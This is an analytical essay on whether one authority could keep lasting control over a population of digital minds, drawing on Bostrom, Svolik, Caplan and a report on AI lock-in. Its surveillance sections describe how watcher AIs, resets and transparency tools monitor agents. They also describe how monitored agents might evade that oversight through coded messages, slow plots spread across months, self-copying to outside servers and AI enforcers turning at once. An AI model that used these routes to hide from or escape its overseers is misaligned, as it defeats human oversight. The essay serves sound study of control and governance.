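# Could a single authority keep lasting control over a population of digital agents?

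## What is a singleton, and when is one stable?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level and can suppress any threat to its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in informal remarks in 2002 and set it out more fully in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note published in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* the following year. He meant it as a tool for thinking about the long-run future of humanity, and part of the later argument concerns a future in which many or most minds run as software. The ruler of such a population could watch and punish its subjects in ways that no human government has managed. But the subjects, and the agents who watch them, would also have new ways to work together against the ruler. People who have thought about the question disagree about whether one authority could stay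 in control under those conditions, and for how long.

### Bostrom's definition

In Bostrom's definition, the powers of the agency at the top include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. How large the domain must be depends on who is within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could reach it.

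Bostrom doesn't specify who or what must rule. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, or a human mind that someone copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. He even counts worlds with no ruler in the ordinary sense, if all sufficiently advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, or if everyone follows a moral code that favours its followers and so makes joining worthwhile.

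A singleton is therefore a broader concept than a world government. Its inhabitants might pursue their own conflicting aims, as the citizens of a liberal state do, and elect their leaders. Or a superintelligence might guarantee security and a few other background conditions so discreetly that people hardly notice it from day to day. The *authority* is the agency at the top of a singleton, whatever form it takes.

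All these orders can solve global coordination problems, which is why Bostrom gives them one name. Arms races are costly even when no war follows. A race to colonise space could burn up the resources the colonists are competing for, as happens in the economist Robin Hanson's model of colonisation without a singleton. Unchecked evolution among competing minds could favour traits that nobody would want to spread, and an authority could change which traits are favoured.

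Under a singleton, a whole civilisation shares one government's mistakes. Today, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors. Its people may leave, its neighbours may invade, foreign technology seeps in, and reformers can point to a better-run country next door. A singleton would face none of these outside pressures, so stability, though valuable under a good order, would make a bad one permanent.

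Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he points to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. That trend bears on whether a singleton will form, but it is poor evidence of how long one would last, since many of the large units collapsed.

### Minds that run as software

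An *emulation* is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Holden Karnofsky calls such beings digital people. In the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine a simulated version of themselves that reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as they would.

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes this from simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, whereas emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them. Engineers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and of the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they would not have to understand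 how the brain produces thought. An authority might therefore run billions of minds without being able to tell from their code what any of them was thinking. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "currently only a theoretical technology", and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

AI systems do exist, and they share with emulations the features that matter for control. A *digital agent* is any mind or goal-directed system that runs as software, whether it began as a scan of a person or as a program that engineers trained. Unlike a body, software can be copied, saved, reset, and run at different speeds.

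Most of the political argument depends on copying. Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a government with one loyal emulation could copy it billions of times and staff its army, bureaucracy and police with the copies. (A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.) There might be one copy for each resident who isn't a copy. Each copy starts with the motives and loyalties the original had when it was copied. The copies then diverge because they have different experiences, and because noise alone can make two emulations of one brain behave differently.

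An operator can also save an agent's complete state and run it again later. A ruler can therefore be restored after an assassination or accident and continue to rule. Rebels can be restored too, so deleting a running rebel does not eliminate it if a saved copy survives on another machine.

To *reset* an agent is to replace it with a fresh copy of an earlier saved state. The copy has none of what the agent learned after that state was saved, including any grievance. Shulman proposed that each loyal copy in the police force should work for a short period and then be replaced by a fresh one, so that the force would never drift from its original ideology. Karnofsky extended the idea from agents to their surroundings in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*. He imagined the head of a digital community reprogramming the virtual environment in which all the citizens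 live, so that whenever something was about to change who held power, the environment would block the action or return to an earlier state.

Karnofsky suggests that digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, and that operators could slow them down to save money. At a thousand times human speed, for example, an agent gets nearly three years of thinking time in a day. A conspiracy among agents that fast could be over before a human official had read the first report of it, but police running at the same speed would not have this problem.

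So each of these properties can help both rulers and rebels, and who benefits depends largely on who controls the hardware. Karnofsky observes that someone who controlled a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person, but he also notes that an outsider could still destroy, hack or alter the server. A subject who copied itself to a machine beyond the authority's reach would benefit from all four properties itself.

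### What it would mean for an authority to last

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence, so a singleton is stable by definition, and an authority that its subjects later overthrow was never one. The substantive question is whether any authority could meet that definition, and for how long.

Perhaps no agency could have the power that Bostrom describes, if his description is taken literally. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may delay it for a finite time. If every possible agency faces such a threat, none has the power Bostrom describes.

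*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for at least millions of years. One limit it recognises is that usable resources will eventually run out, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics. But most people would call a regime lasting if it survived until then. It seems better to treat the first power in Bostrom's definition, the ability to prevent threats to the singleton's own existence and supremacy, as a matter of degree, and to ask how long an authority could hold out, against which threats, and with what probability.

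Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it effectively prevent internal challenges from emerging. If that condition holds, the conclusion nearly repeats the definition of a singleton. Bostrom offers no evidence that the technology will develop in this way, and he names cryptography as one technology that might work against it. Its greater use, he says, "may make it harder for certain types of singleton to form", namely those that rely on strong centralised control. His remark is about formation, but an authority already in place would face much the same difficulty if its subjects could exchange messages it could not read. This is relevant to digital agents because they would live entirely on computers.

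Much of this literature uses the term *lock-in* for a point after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it more exactly. A feature is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition, and so is a scattering of independent colonists through space that makes a singleton permanently impossible.

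In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Karnofsky uses the word more narrowly, for a state in which things like who is in power or which ideology dominates stay fixed indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". He concedes that his earlier case for expecting such a state was "pretty hand-wavy".

Stable rule, stable values and good rule can each exist without the others. An authority might hold power for a million years while its aims changed beyond recognition, and a democratic singleton would deliberately allow such change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that is stable except for a few sources of change it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an authority could make revolution impossible and still let its citizens change the system. Values might also outlast the ruler who first imposed them, if the successor shared them.

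An order can be stable in either sense without being good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently. Shulman made a similar point in 2010 about his copied police, who could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or enforce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

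### Five kinds of threat

An authority could lose its position, or stop pursuing the purposes it held that position for, through outside attack, revolt by the governed, betrayal by its enforcers, value drift, or slow decay.

Attack from outside needs an outsider, and an Earth under one government has none to begin with. Emigrants could supply one. Anyone who escaped into unclaimed space could build a civilisation there until it posed a threat, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel. Alien civilisations are the harder case, because they might already be stronger at first contact and no amount of policing at home would have prevented it. (Asteroids and supervolcanoes come from outside the political order too, but they do not adapt to an authority's precautions, and an authority that kept copies of everything it needed in many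 places would survive all but the rarest of them.)

In some rebellions from within, the regime's own soldiers or security forces launch the coup or stand aside when they could have stopped it, while in others they resist throughout and lose. The same distinction applies to a digital population, where *governed agents* are subject to the authority but do not enforce its rule, and *enforcers* watch, judge and punish on its behalf. Governed agents who revolt have to beat the enforcers, which takes numbers, weapons, or a way of acting all at once before anybody can respond. Enforcers who revolt already have weapons and access to the servers. If they are all copies of one saved mind, an argument or flaw that turns one of them against the authority may turn the rest at about the same time.

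*Value drift*, which is change in an agent's goals as it learns and gathers experience, can happen without any rebellion, and it can happen to the authority itself. Digital error correction keeps a computer's data intact and its programs running correctly, but it does not prevent value drift, because an agent can process new information correctly and still end up wanting something else. Goals kept separate from the rest of an agent's thinking, for example as an explicit formula, could perhaps survive any amount of learning. Human goals seem to be spread across many heuristics and intuitions, and if digital agents' goals are too, it is hard to be confident that they will stay the same. A goal can also change because the concepts in it change, even if nobody alters the goal directly. An authority whose purpose was to preserve democracy would have to decide what democracy meant when each voter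 could make a thousand copies of themselves overnight.

A singleton may decay slowly, keeping its goals while losing the ability to pursue them. Hanson raises this possibility in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that large software systems accumulate haphazard changes until once-separate parts depend on one another and each further change is harder to make. Restructuring helps for a time, but people almost always end up discarding the system and writing a new one. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. By contrast, biospheres and industries with many diverse firms keep innovating.

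Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to, and his comparisons are loose. Unlike an empire, a digital authority could restore an earlier version of its software, but the restored version would have to govern a world that had since changed.

Guarding against one of these threats can worsen another. The surest protection against value drift is to avoid encountering anything new, so *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that would halt philosophy, technology and, in the extreme, all social change. It grants that such an institution might fail to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Inflexibility is also a large part of what Hanson means by rot. He adds that when the threat of outside competition weakens, large political systems can spend more energy on internal conflict and on using their position to extract wealth. An authority that removed its last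 outside rival would also remove one of the pressures that keep a government functioning.

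## Why have human dictatorships fallen, and which causes would remain?

No singleton has ever existed, so the closest evidence on how one might end comes from dictatorships over single countries. These had foreign rivals, aging rulers, and soldiers and police who could change sides. A digital authority might have none of these weaknesses, so it matters which of them brought the dictatorships down.

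### How autocrats lose power

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to their own colleagues rather than to a popular uprising. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik gathered data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could clearly establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
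|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of President Kwame Nkrumah by Ghanaian officers in 1966. Coups remain the most common way for dictators to lose power even when he excludes rulers who lasted less than a year, so weak newcomers alone do not explain the result.

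The table leaves out rulers who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or hereditary succession. It therefore cannot show how much ageing matters, or that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups.

Other counts vary with the researcher's definition of a coup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites two datasets. Archigos, which covers political leaders, records about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them by coup. The Global Instances of Coups dataset records 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Although the totals differ widely, insiders account for most of the irregular exits in Archigos, and they are also the majority in Svolik's data.

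Crowds may matter more than such counts suggest, since insiders sometimes act because protesters are already in the streets, and some rulers resign before anyone forces them out. But enforcers can also decide the outcome of an uprising. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timişoara, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. This popular uprising might well have failed if the army had kept obeying him.

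Svolik explains why insiders matter by describing the bargain between a dictator and his allies. Few dictators have enough resources to rule alone, so they share power with generals, party leaders or traditional elites, but no independent authority exists to enforce the terms. The allies' only real protection is the threat to replace the dictator. They can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, and he can exploit their doubt by taking a little more power at a time. If several such attempts succeed, the allies may no longer be able to stop him.

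Svolik calls a ruler in this position an established autocrat, and he expects such rulers to be rare. They also tend to lose power in different ways than other dictators. A foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

A coup may replace a leader without ending the regime. After Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. If the authority at the top of a singleton were a party or a council, it could survive many coups against its leaders.

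### Successors and richer neighbours

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could one day rule the whole world and stay in power. He focuses on regimes more than individual rulers. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

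Totalitarian regimes might be short-lived by nature, in which case there is little to fear in the long run. Or their short lives might be a lucky accident that later totalitarians could learn to avoid. Caplan takes the second possibility seriously because he thinks the regimes faced a dilemma that changed circumstances could remove.

A totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if his successors are as committed as he was, and they are more likely to stay committed if they know little of life elsewhere. But a regime with freer rivals has to keep up with them, which requires exposing potential successors to demoralising outside influences. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other societies were so obviously richer and happier.

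He makes the point about successors more bluntly in a 2010 Econlib post, arguing that Mikhail Gorbachev's generation of leaders were not ruthless enough to keep power. He thinks that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents and eventually reaching anyone who had ever visited the West, and would still have been in charge in 2010.

The dilemma would disappear under a world government, because the regime would have no rivals to fall behind and its officials would have no richer neighbours to compare themselves with. Caplan therefore calls movement towards world government the great political danger. He considers anything that solves the problem of succession to be the great technological danger. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand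 years and last at least a thousand years, though he admits that the figure involves guesswork.

Some accounts of the Soviet collapse fit this argument well. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* describes Gorbachev as a fourth- or fifth-generation leader, born after the Bolsheviks seized power, who found on taking office that his country had lost a sixty-year competition with the West. Both of Caplan's causes are present in this account, since Gorbachev was a later successor and could see how much better his rivals had done.

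Caplan's case fits the decline in terror, which came soon after Stalin's death, better than it fits the Soviet economic system, which lasted another three decades. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders repeatedly chose the status quo from 1930 to 1985, apart from cosmetic reforms, although Stalin's successors could have chosen deep economic reform soon after his death. The top post changed hands several times in those years, but the economic system stayed much the same. A succession seems to give a regime an opportunity to change without making change likely.

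China also fits his argument poorly, but for a different reason. Deng was a veteran of the revolution, so the weaker convictions of a later generation can't explain his reforms. The party he helped to lead still governs, but within a few years of Mao's death it had failed to preserve Mao's programme. Whether it has succeeded so far depends on whether its purpose was to hold power or to preserve that programme.

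Outside rivals can also help a dictator. In a discussion of *1984* in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* book club, a reader reminded Caplan of his argument that war is an effective way to justify ruthless repression at home. The rulers of a world government would benefit from having no foreign rivals, but they could not use a foreign enemy to justify repression.

There is no clear historical example of a large state without serious rivals. In a comment on Caplan's Econlib post, Tim Worstall suggested ancient Egypt, which he thought had lasted for thousands of years because nothing from outside pushed it to change. But central rule in Egypt broke down more than once and different dynasties restored it, so the culture lasted much longer than any one government.

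### Would dictators who never aged rule much longer?

If tyrannies weaken because tyrants die, a cure for ageing should keep tyrants in power much longer. Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* with Bostrom, tried to measure this effect using databases of political leaders. He described the results in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018).

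Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard, in this case, is the rate at which leaders who are still in power lose it. In its simplest form the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × age)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after t years in office and β measures how steeply the hazard rises with the leader's age. Once a researcher has estimated β from the data, she can stop the age term from growing and calculate how long leaders would last if they never got older.

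The answer was about four more years on average, added to an average of 12 years or more. A new dictator has many enemies and runs a high risk of losing power quickly. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low for a time, and then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. But Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. The estimate is rough, because it comes from what he called "a little statistical model", and *AGI and Lock-in* still described the results as forthcoming in 2023.

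Caplan and Sandberg can both be right about the past because Sandberg measures how long a leader stays in office, while Caplan asks how long a regime keeps its ideology. A coup that replaces one committed communist with another may leave the ideology unchanged, but China's economic policy changed within a few years of Mao's death. So ageing could have little effect on how often leaders are replaced in general and still have led to the most important ideological changes in the Soviet Union and China.

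They disagree about the future. If colleagues would still overthrow an ageless ruler a few years later, a cure for ageing would delay successions without ending them, and the regime could soften under each new ruler. Caplan's fear is justified only if the ruler is far safer from overthrow than the average dictator, as Stalin may have been. Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan gave an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, and that Sandberg disagreed.

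A rough calculation, which neither of them made, shows how far apart these views are. If rulers last 16 years on average and their risk of losing power is constant, that risk is about one in 16 each year. At that rate, a ruler in power in 1953 would have had about a 2% chance of still ruling 65 years later. For that chance to be 80%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 290.

Stalin's real risk was probably lower than average, because he was an established autocrat in Svolik's sense, meaning his allies could no longer credibly threaten him. Nobody knows whether it was eighteen times lower. An average is also a poor guide to the few rulers at the extreme. If one dictator in fifty could have held on for a thousand years, we couldn't tell from the records, because all of them died within a normal human lifespan.

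### Which causes would digital agents remove?

*AGI and Lock-in* traces the past instability of governments to foreign intervention, ageing and death, technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, asks why no emperor or dictator who wanted to keep things the same forever succeeded. His list of causes overlaps with the first but adds population turnover, chaos, natural events, and the fact that most modern governments want to improve things.

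Death is the easiest cause to remove, since software does not age and a saved copy could replace a murdered ruler. This assumes that nobody would dispute the copy's right to take over. If several copies of the ruler ran at once, the authority would need a way to decide which was in charge, and the problem of succession could return. An ageless ruler would also give everyone else a reason to act against it sooner, because an heir who might have waited ten years for a human ruler to die could no longer expect to inherit.

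Turnover among the governed could be much slower or much faster than the change of generations among humans. Karnofsky thinks that a very productive population without ageing or death might soon fill whatever space it had, and then its membership would change little or not at all. That holds only if the authority controls copying. If agents could copy themselves freely, one faction might outnumber the rest in an afternoon.

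Making a population digital would not by itself prevent foreign intervention, because digital societies could still attack one another. Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change most likely to persist, but he suggests some ways it might end. The first developer of sufficiently advanced AI might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of a technological lead of several centuries and use it to consolidate power on Earth, if rivals did not copy its discoveries first. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to encroach on each other, though somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack, which nobody can know yet.

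A lasting peace between separate societies would remove the military threat, but officials in one society could still make Caplan's comparison by seeing how people lived in another. *AGI and Lock-in* illustrates how outsiders can exert influence without invading with the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Only a world government, or borders that let no information through, would prevent such influence. The absence of a world government so far is weak evidence that there will never be one, because the technology to run one has not existed for long.

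New technology has changed what people value and which groups prosper. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such changes would stop once a civilisation had invented all the major technologies. New technology might lose its political importance sooner if one coalition were already so dominant, and had so many loyal AI systems, that no invention could give a weak faction the advantage.

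Until invention ends, digital minds would probably make an authority's hold on power less stable. They could do research much faster than humans, and if power shifts and wars sped up in proportion, people would see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. An authority that took power early would have to survive this period to benefit from the end of invention.

Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that even a government officially in charge of a society can monitor and control only a little of what goes on in it. Control of the servers would greatly weaken this cause of collapse, provided the authority could understand what it observed and all the agents stayed on machines it controlled. Natural events would also matter less, because digital people need few resources.

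Internal rebellion is the hardest cause to assess. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI systems aligned with the regime could replace its human supporters, leaving no soldiers to launch a coup or stand aside during one. It also argues that a large enough difference in power would make a revolt by everyone else hopeless. Both claims depend on whether the AI enforcers would stay loyal and whether the governed agents could act together.

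Even if enforcers were perfectly loyal, part of Svolik's problem would remain. If five founders shared control of a billion obedient enforcers, each founder would still have to fear the other four. The enforcers would need to know whom to obey when the founders disagreed, and ambitious founders would try to control any rule that settled this in advance. A single ruler would avoid the problem, but he would probably have needed allies to gain power, and they would have strong reason to stop him from becoming an established autocrat.

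An authority's wish to improve things depends on its own goals, whether its subjects are human or digital. Karnofsky expects the scope for improvement to shrink as technology advances, which might tempt some government to keep things as they are. He adds that a society that isn't locked in will keep getting new chances to become so, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. This argument assumes that attempts at lock-in succeed, because if most fail, more chances will mostly produce more failures.

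Neither list includes bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) proposes that repression and poor judgement reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler safer from day to day, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for their loyalty and cares less about their competence. An earlier version of the paper gives Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation drive as examples of monumental miscalculations that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent. Mistakes like these sometimes bring a regime down.

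A ruler of digital agents might not have to choose between loyal advisers and able ones, because a single adviser who was both could be copied for every post. But the copies would all share her blind spots, and if the ruler reset any copy that brought unwelcome news, the advice would get worse even if none of them were afraid to speak.

### Arguing from dictatorships to a digital authority

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that we can't infer that a digital authority would fall from the fall of human dictatorships, because the causes of past instability might play a much smaller part in future. This argument is good as far as it goes. No past regime has been free of foreign rivals, ageing and human enforcers all at once, so history can't show whether such a regime would last.

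We also can't safely infer that an authority would last once technology had removed the known causes of collapse. Removing one cause leaves a ruler exposed to the rest, which is why a world without ageing adds only four years in Sandberg's model. Coups account for 205 of the 303 forced exits in Svolik's counts. If each kind of forced removal happened at a steady rate, independently of the others, preventing every coup and nothing else would roughly triple the average time before removal. Preventing every uprising, assassination, foreign intervention and forced transition to democracy, but no coups, would lengthen it by only about half. Neither change would make rule close to permanent. An authority that wanted to last for thousands of years would have to reduce almost every kind of risk at once.

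The causes are not independent. Fear of a foreign enemy can hold a ruling group together, and the expectation that a ruler will die can keep his heirs patient, so removing one danger may increase another. Removing one can also reduce several others, as Caplan expects world government to do. A list drawn from human history will also leave out dangers that only software makes possible, such as a flaw that affects a billion identical enforcers on the same day.

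Conflict among insiders seems the most likely of the historical causes to remain under a digital authority. The conflict Svolik describes requires only two or more agents who share power, want different things, and have nobody above them to enforce their bargain, whereas invasion requires a foreign power and natural death requires a biological body. A digital authority could meet Svolik's conditions as easily as a military junta does.

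## Could every digital agent be watched?

An authority can't stop a revolt or a coup it doesn't know about, and citizens who hate a regime have good reason to hide their feelings. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, calls this the dictator's vertical information problem. A ruler who can't tell the radicals who might organise a protest from the moderates who might join it has to buy off the whole population with welfare and public services, although arresting the radicals would be cheaper. A ruler who owned the computers his subjects ran on would start with far better information.

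### What the owner of the hardware can see

A digital agent runs on somebody's machine, and the machine's owner can record the agent's inputs (what it sees, hears or reads), its outputs (what it says, writes or does), and the messages it exchanges with other agents. The owner can also record the agent's internal states, the values in memory from which its next thought follows. Police who bug a flat can overhear some of what people say there, but they have never had a record of every neuron in a suspect's brain.

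The owner can also do things to an agent that nobody can do to a person. The owner can pause an agent partway through a computation and examine it for as long as it likes. With a saved state and a full log of the inputs, including any random numbers the program used, the owner can replay the same hour to check something it missed. It can also change one input and see whether the agent would have acted differently.

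But an authority could see all this without understanding it. The internal state of a large neural network is a list of billions of numbers, with no labels to show which of them represent a plan or a grudge. An emulation would be no easier to read. Even plain messages can mislead, because two agents may have agreed on a code in which harmless-looking sentences carry another meaning.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers how far transparency tools, which translate a system's internal computations into something a supervisor can interpret, might close this gap. It cites a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, came to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail. People couldn't do that much work on every part of a large network, but many copies of a human-level AI perhaps could, though future systems may be more complex and harder to analyse. According to the report, it is more likely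 than not that an institution could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent if it chose them partly for being readable and spent heavily on analysing them.

That estimate is about agents the authority has designed or selected. An authority might also have to govern emulated humans, whose brains nobody designed to be readable, and AI systems that its former rivals trained. For emulations, *AGI and Lock-in* describes a method in which examiners could hold thousands of conversations with copies of one person, making some copies anxious and others relaxed, giving some of them simulated drugs, and using trained models to check their brain activity for signs of lying. This would probably reveal a great deal about the person at the moment of copying. It would be an efficient way to vet one mind before copying it a billion times. But a billion agents who had each lived a different life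 would each need a separate examination, and the results would go out of date as the agents changed.

In 2026, developers could still read much of the reasoning their models wrote out, but they couldn't be sure it included everything that led to an answer, and they could interpret only parts of the underlying computation.

### One watcher for each agent

If software can't interpret an agent's mind automatically, another mind can at least watch what the agent does. Shulman proposes running one loyal copy for each of the other residents to do this. Human police forces have never come near that ratio, because officers need food, sleep and a salary. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the same arrangement, with one reliably loyal AI constantly watching each member of the population who isn't loyal, and argues that it would not be prohibitively expensive.

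*AGI and Lock-in* bases its estimate on the 2022 price of renting eight A100s, Nvidia processors built for AI work, which was about $10 an hour. Eight A100s could perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. As an illustration, a watcher running on this hardware day and night would cost about $87,600 a year. One watcher for each of the world's eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output in 2022, and would take 64 billion chips. The paper acknowledges that the chips that existed then could have run at most a few million models of this size.

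It predicts that the price will fall, since the cost of computing has historically dropped by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that range has held since 2022, the same computing power would rent for about $1 to $5 an hour in 2026, although heavy demand for AI chips can keep rents high even as the chips improve. At those rates, a hundredfold fall from the 2022 price would take 8 to 26 years and bring the bill for eight billion people down to $7 trillion a year. That is a huge sum, but a world that AI had made much richer could pay it.

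This calculation works for a population of humans, whose number doesn't depend on the price of computing. A population of digital agents would grow as computing became cheaper. If the price fell a hundredfold, the authority could afford a hundred times as many watchers, but everyone else could afford a hundred times as many agents, and the watchers would be no less stretched than before. For digital agents, the quantity that matters is the number of watchers per agent. If there are *r* watchers for each governed agent, and each watcher uses *k* times as much computing as the agent it watches, then surveillance takes up this share of the total:

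share = rk / (1 + rk)

The formula does not include the price of computing. When watchers and agents are the same size (*k* = 1), it gives the following results.

| Watchers per agent | Share of all computing | Attention each agent gets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4 minutes |

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that constant surveillance of each individual would use only a small fraction of productive capacity. This follows if loyal AI systems greatly outnumber the agents who need watching, as they would if an economy with trillions of AI workers had to watch only eight billion humans. If the AI workers needed watching too, surveillance would use half of all productive capacity. An authority could avoid most of that by watching only the agents it had reason to distrust, but it would need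 some other way to identify them.

To watch fast agents, the authority would also need equally fast watchers. It could instead pause the agents until their watchers caught up, or forbid them to run fast, but either choice would slow the economy.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that any serious attempt to destabilise an institution would probably take many actions with a clear potential for danger, so some watcher would very likely notice. But a patient plotter might spread the steps over months and make each look harmless. Resetting the watchers often, as Shulman proposed, could make such a plot harder to detect, because each watcher would remember only its current shift. It would depend on its predecessors' notes, which might leave out earlier steps that had seemed unimportant.

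### The high-tech panopticon and its false alarms

To save resources, simple software could do most of the watching and call in an intelligent watcher only when something looks wrong. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes such a system for humans. He worried that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that a handful of people could devastate civilisation. Threats of punishment would not stop someone who was willing to die, so states would have to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

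In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the activity looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Other software and other people monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, continuously watching everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output. That is about 600 times cheaper than a brain-sized watcher at 2022 prices, because most of the time no mind is watching.

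The weakness of this design is that false alarms can far outnumber true ones when plotters are rare. Suppose 1,000 agents in a population of a billion are plotting against the authority, and the software performs very well, detecting 99% of plotters and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent agents. It would raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

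Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. An authority that acted on every alarm in this example would punish about a thousand innocent agents for every plotter. If it screened every agent daily and the errors fell at random, about 31% of innocent agents would set off at least one alarm in a year. Loyal agents would then have much less reason to expect loyalty to keep them safe.

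False alarms are much less serious if an alarm only triggers a closer look. Giving each of the million suspects an hour of a watcher's attention would take about 42,000 watchers working around the clock for a day, a tiny fraction of a population of a billion. If the watchers were as accurate as the first screening, and their errors were independent of its errors, about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocents would remain under suspicion. A third check, equally accurate and independent, would leave 970 plotters and one innocent.

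These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent. Copies of the same watcher will tend to misread the same odd but innocent behaviour, so a third opinion from another copy may add nothing. The ten plotters that the first screening missed are a worse problem. If they escaped by luck, the next day's screening would almost certainly catch them. But if they had found a behaviour that the software doesn't recognise, they would keep escaping, and so would every copy made from them. The 99% detection rate would also come from tests on plotters the authority already knew about, and plotters who know how the system works may not resemble those.

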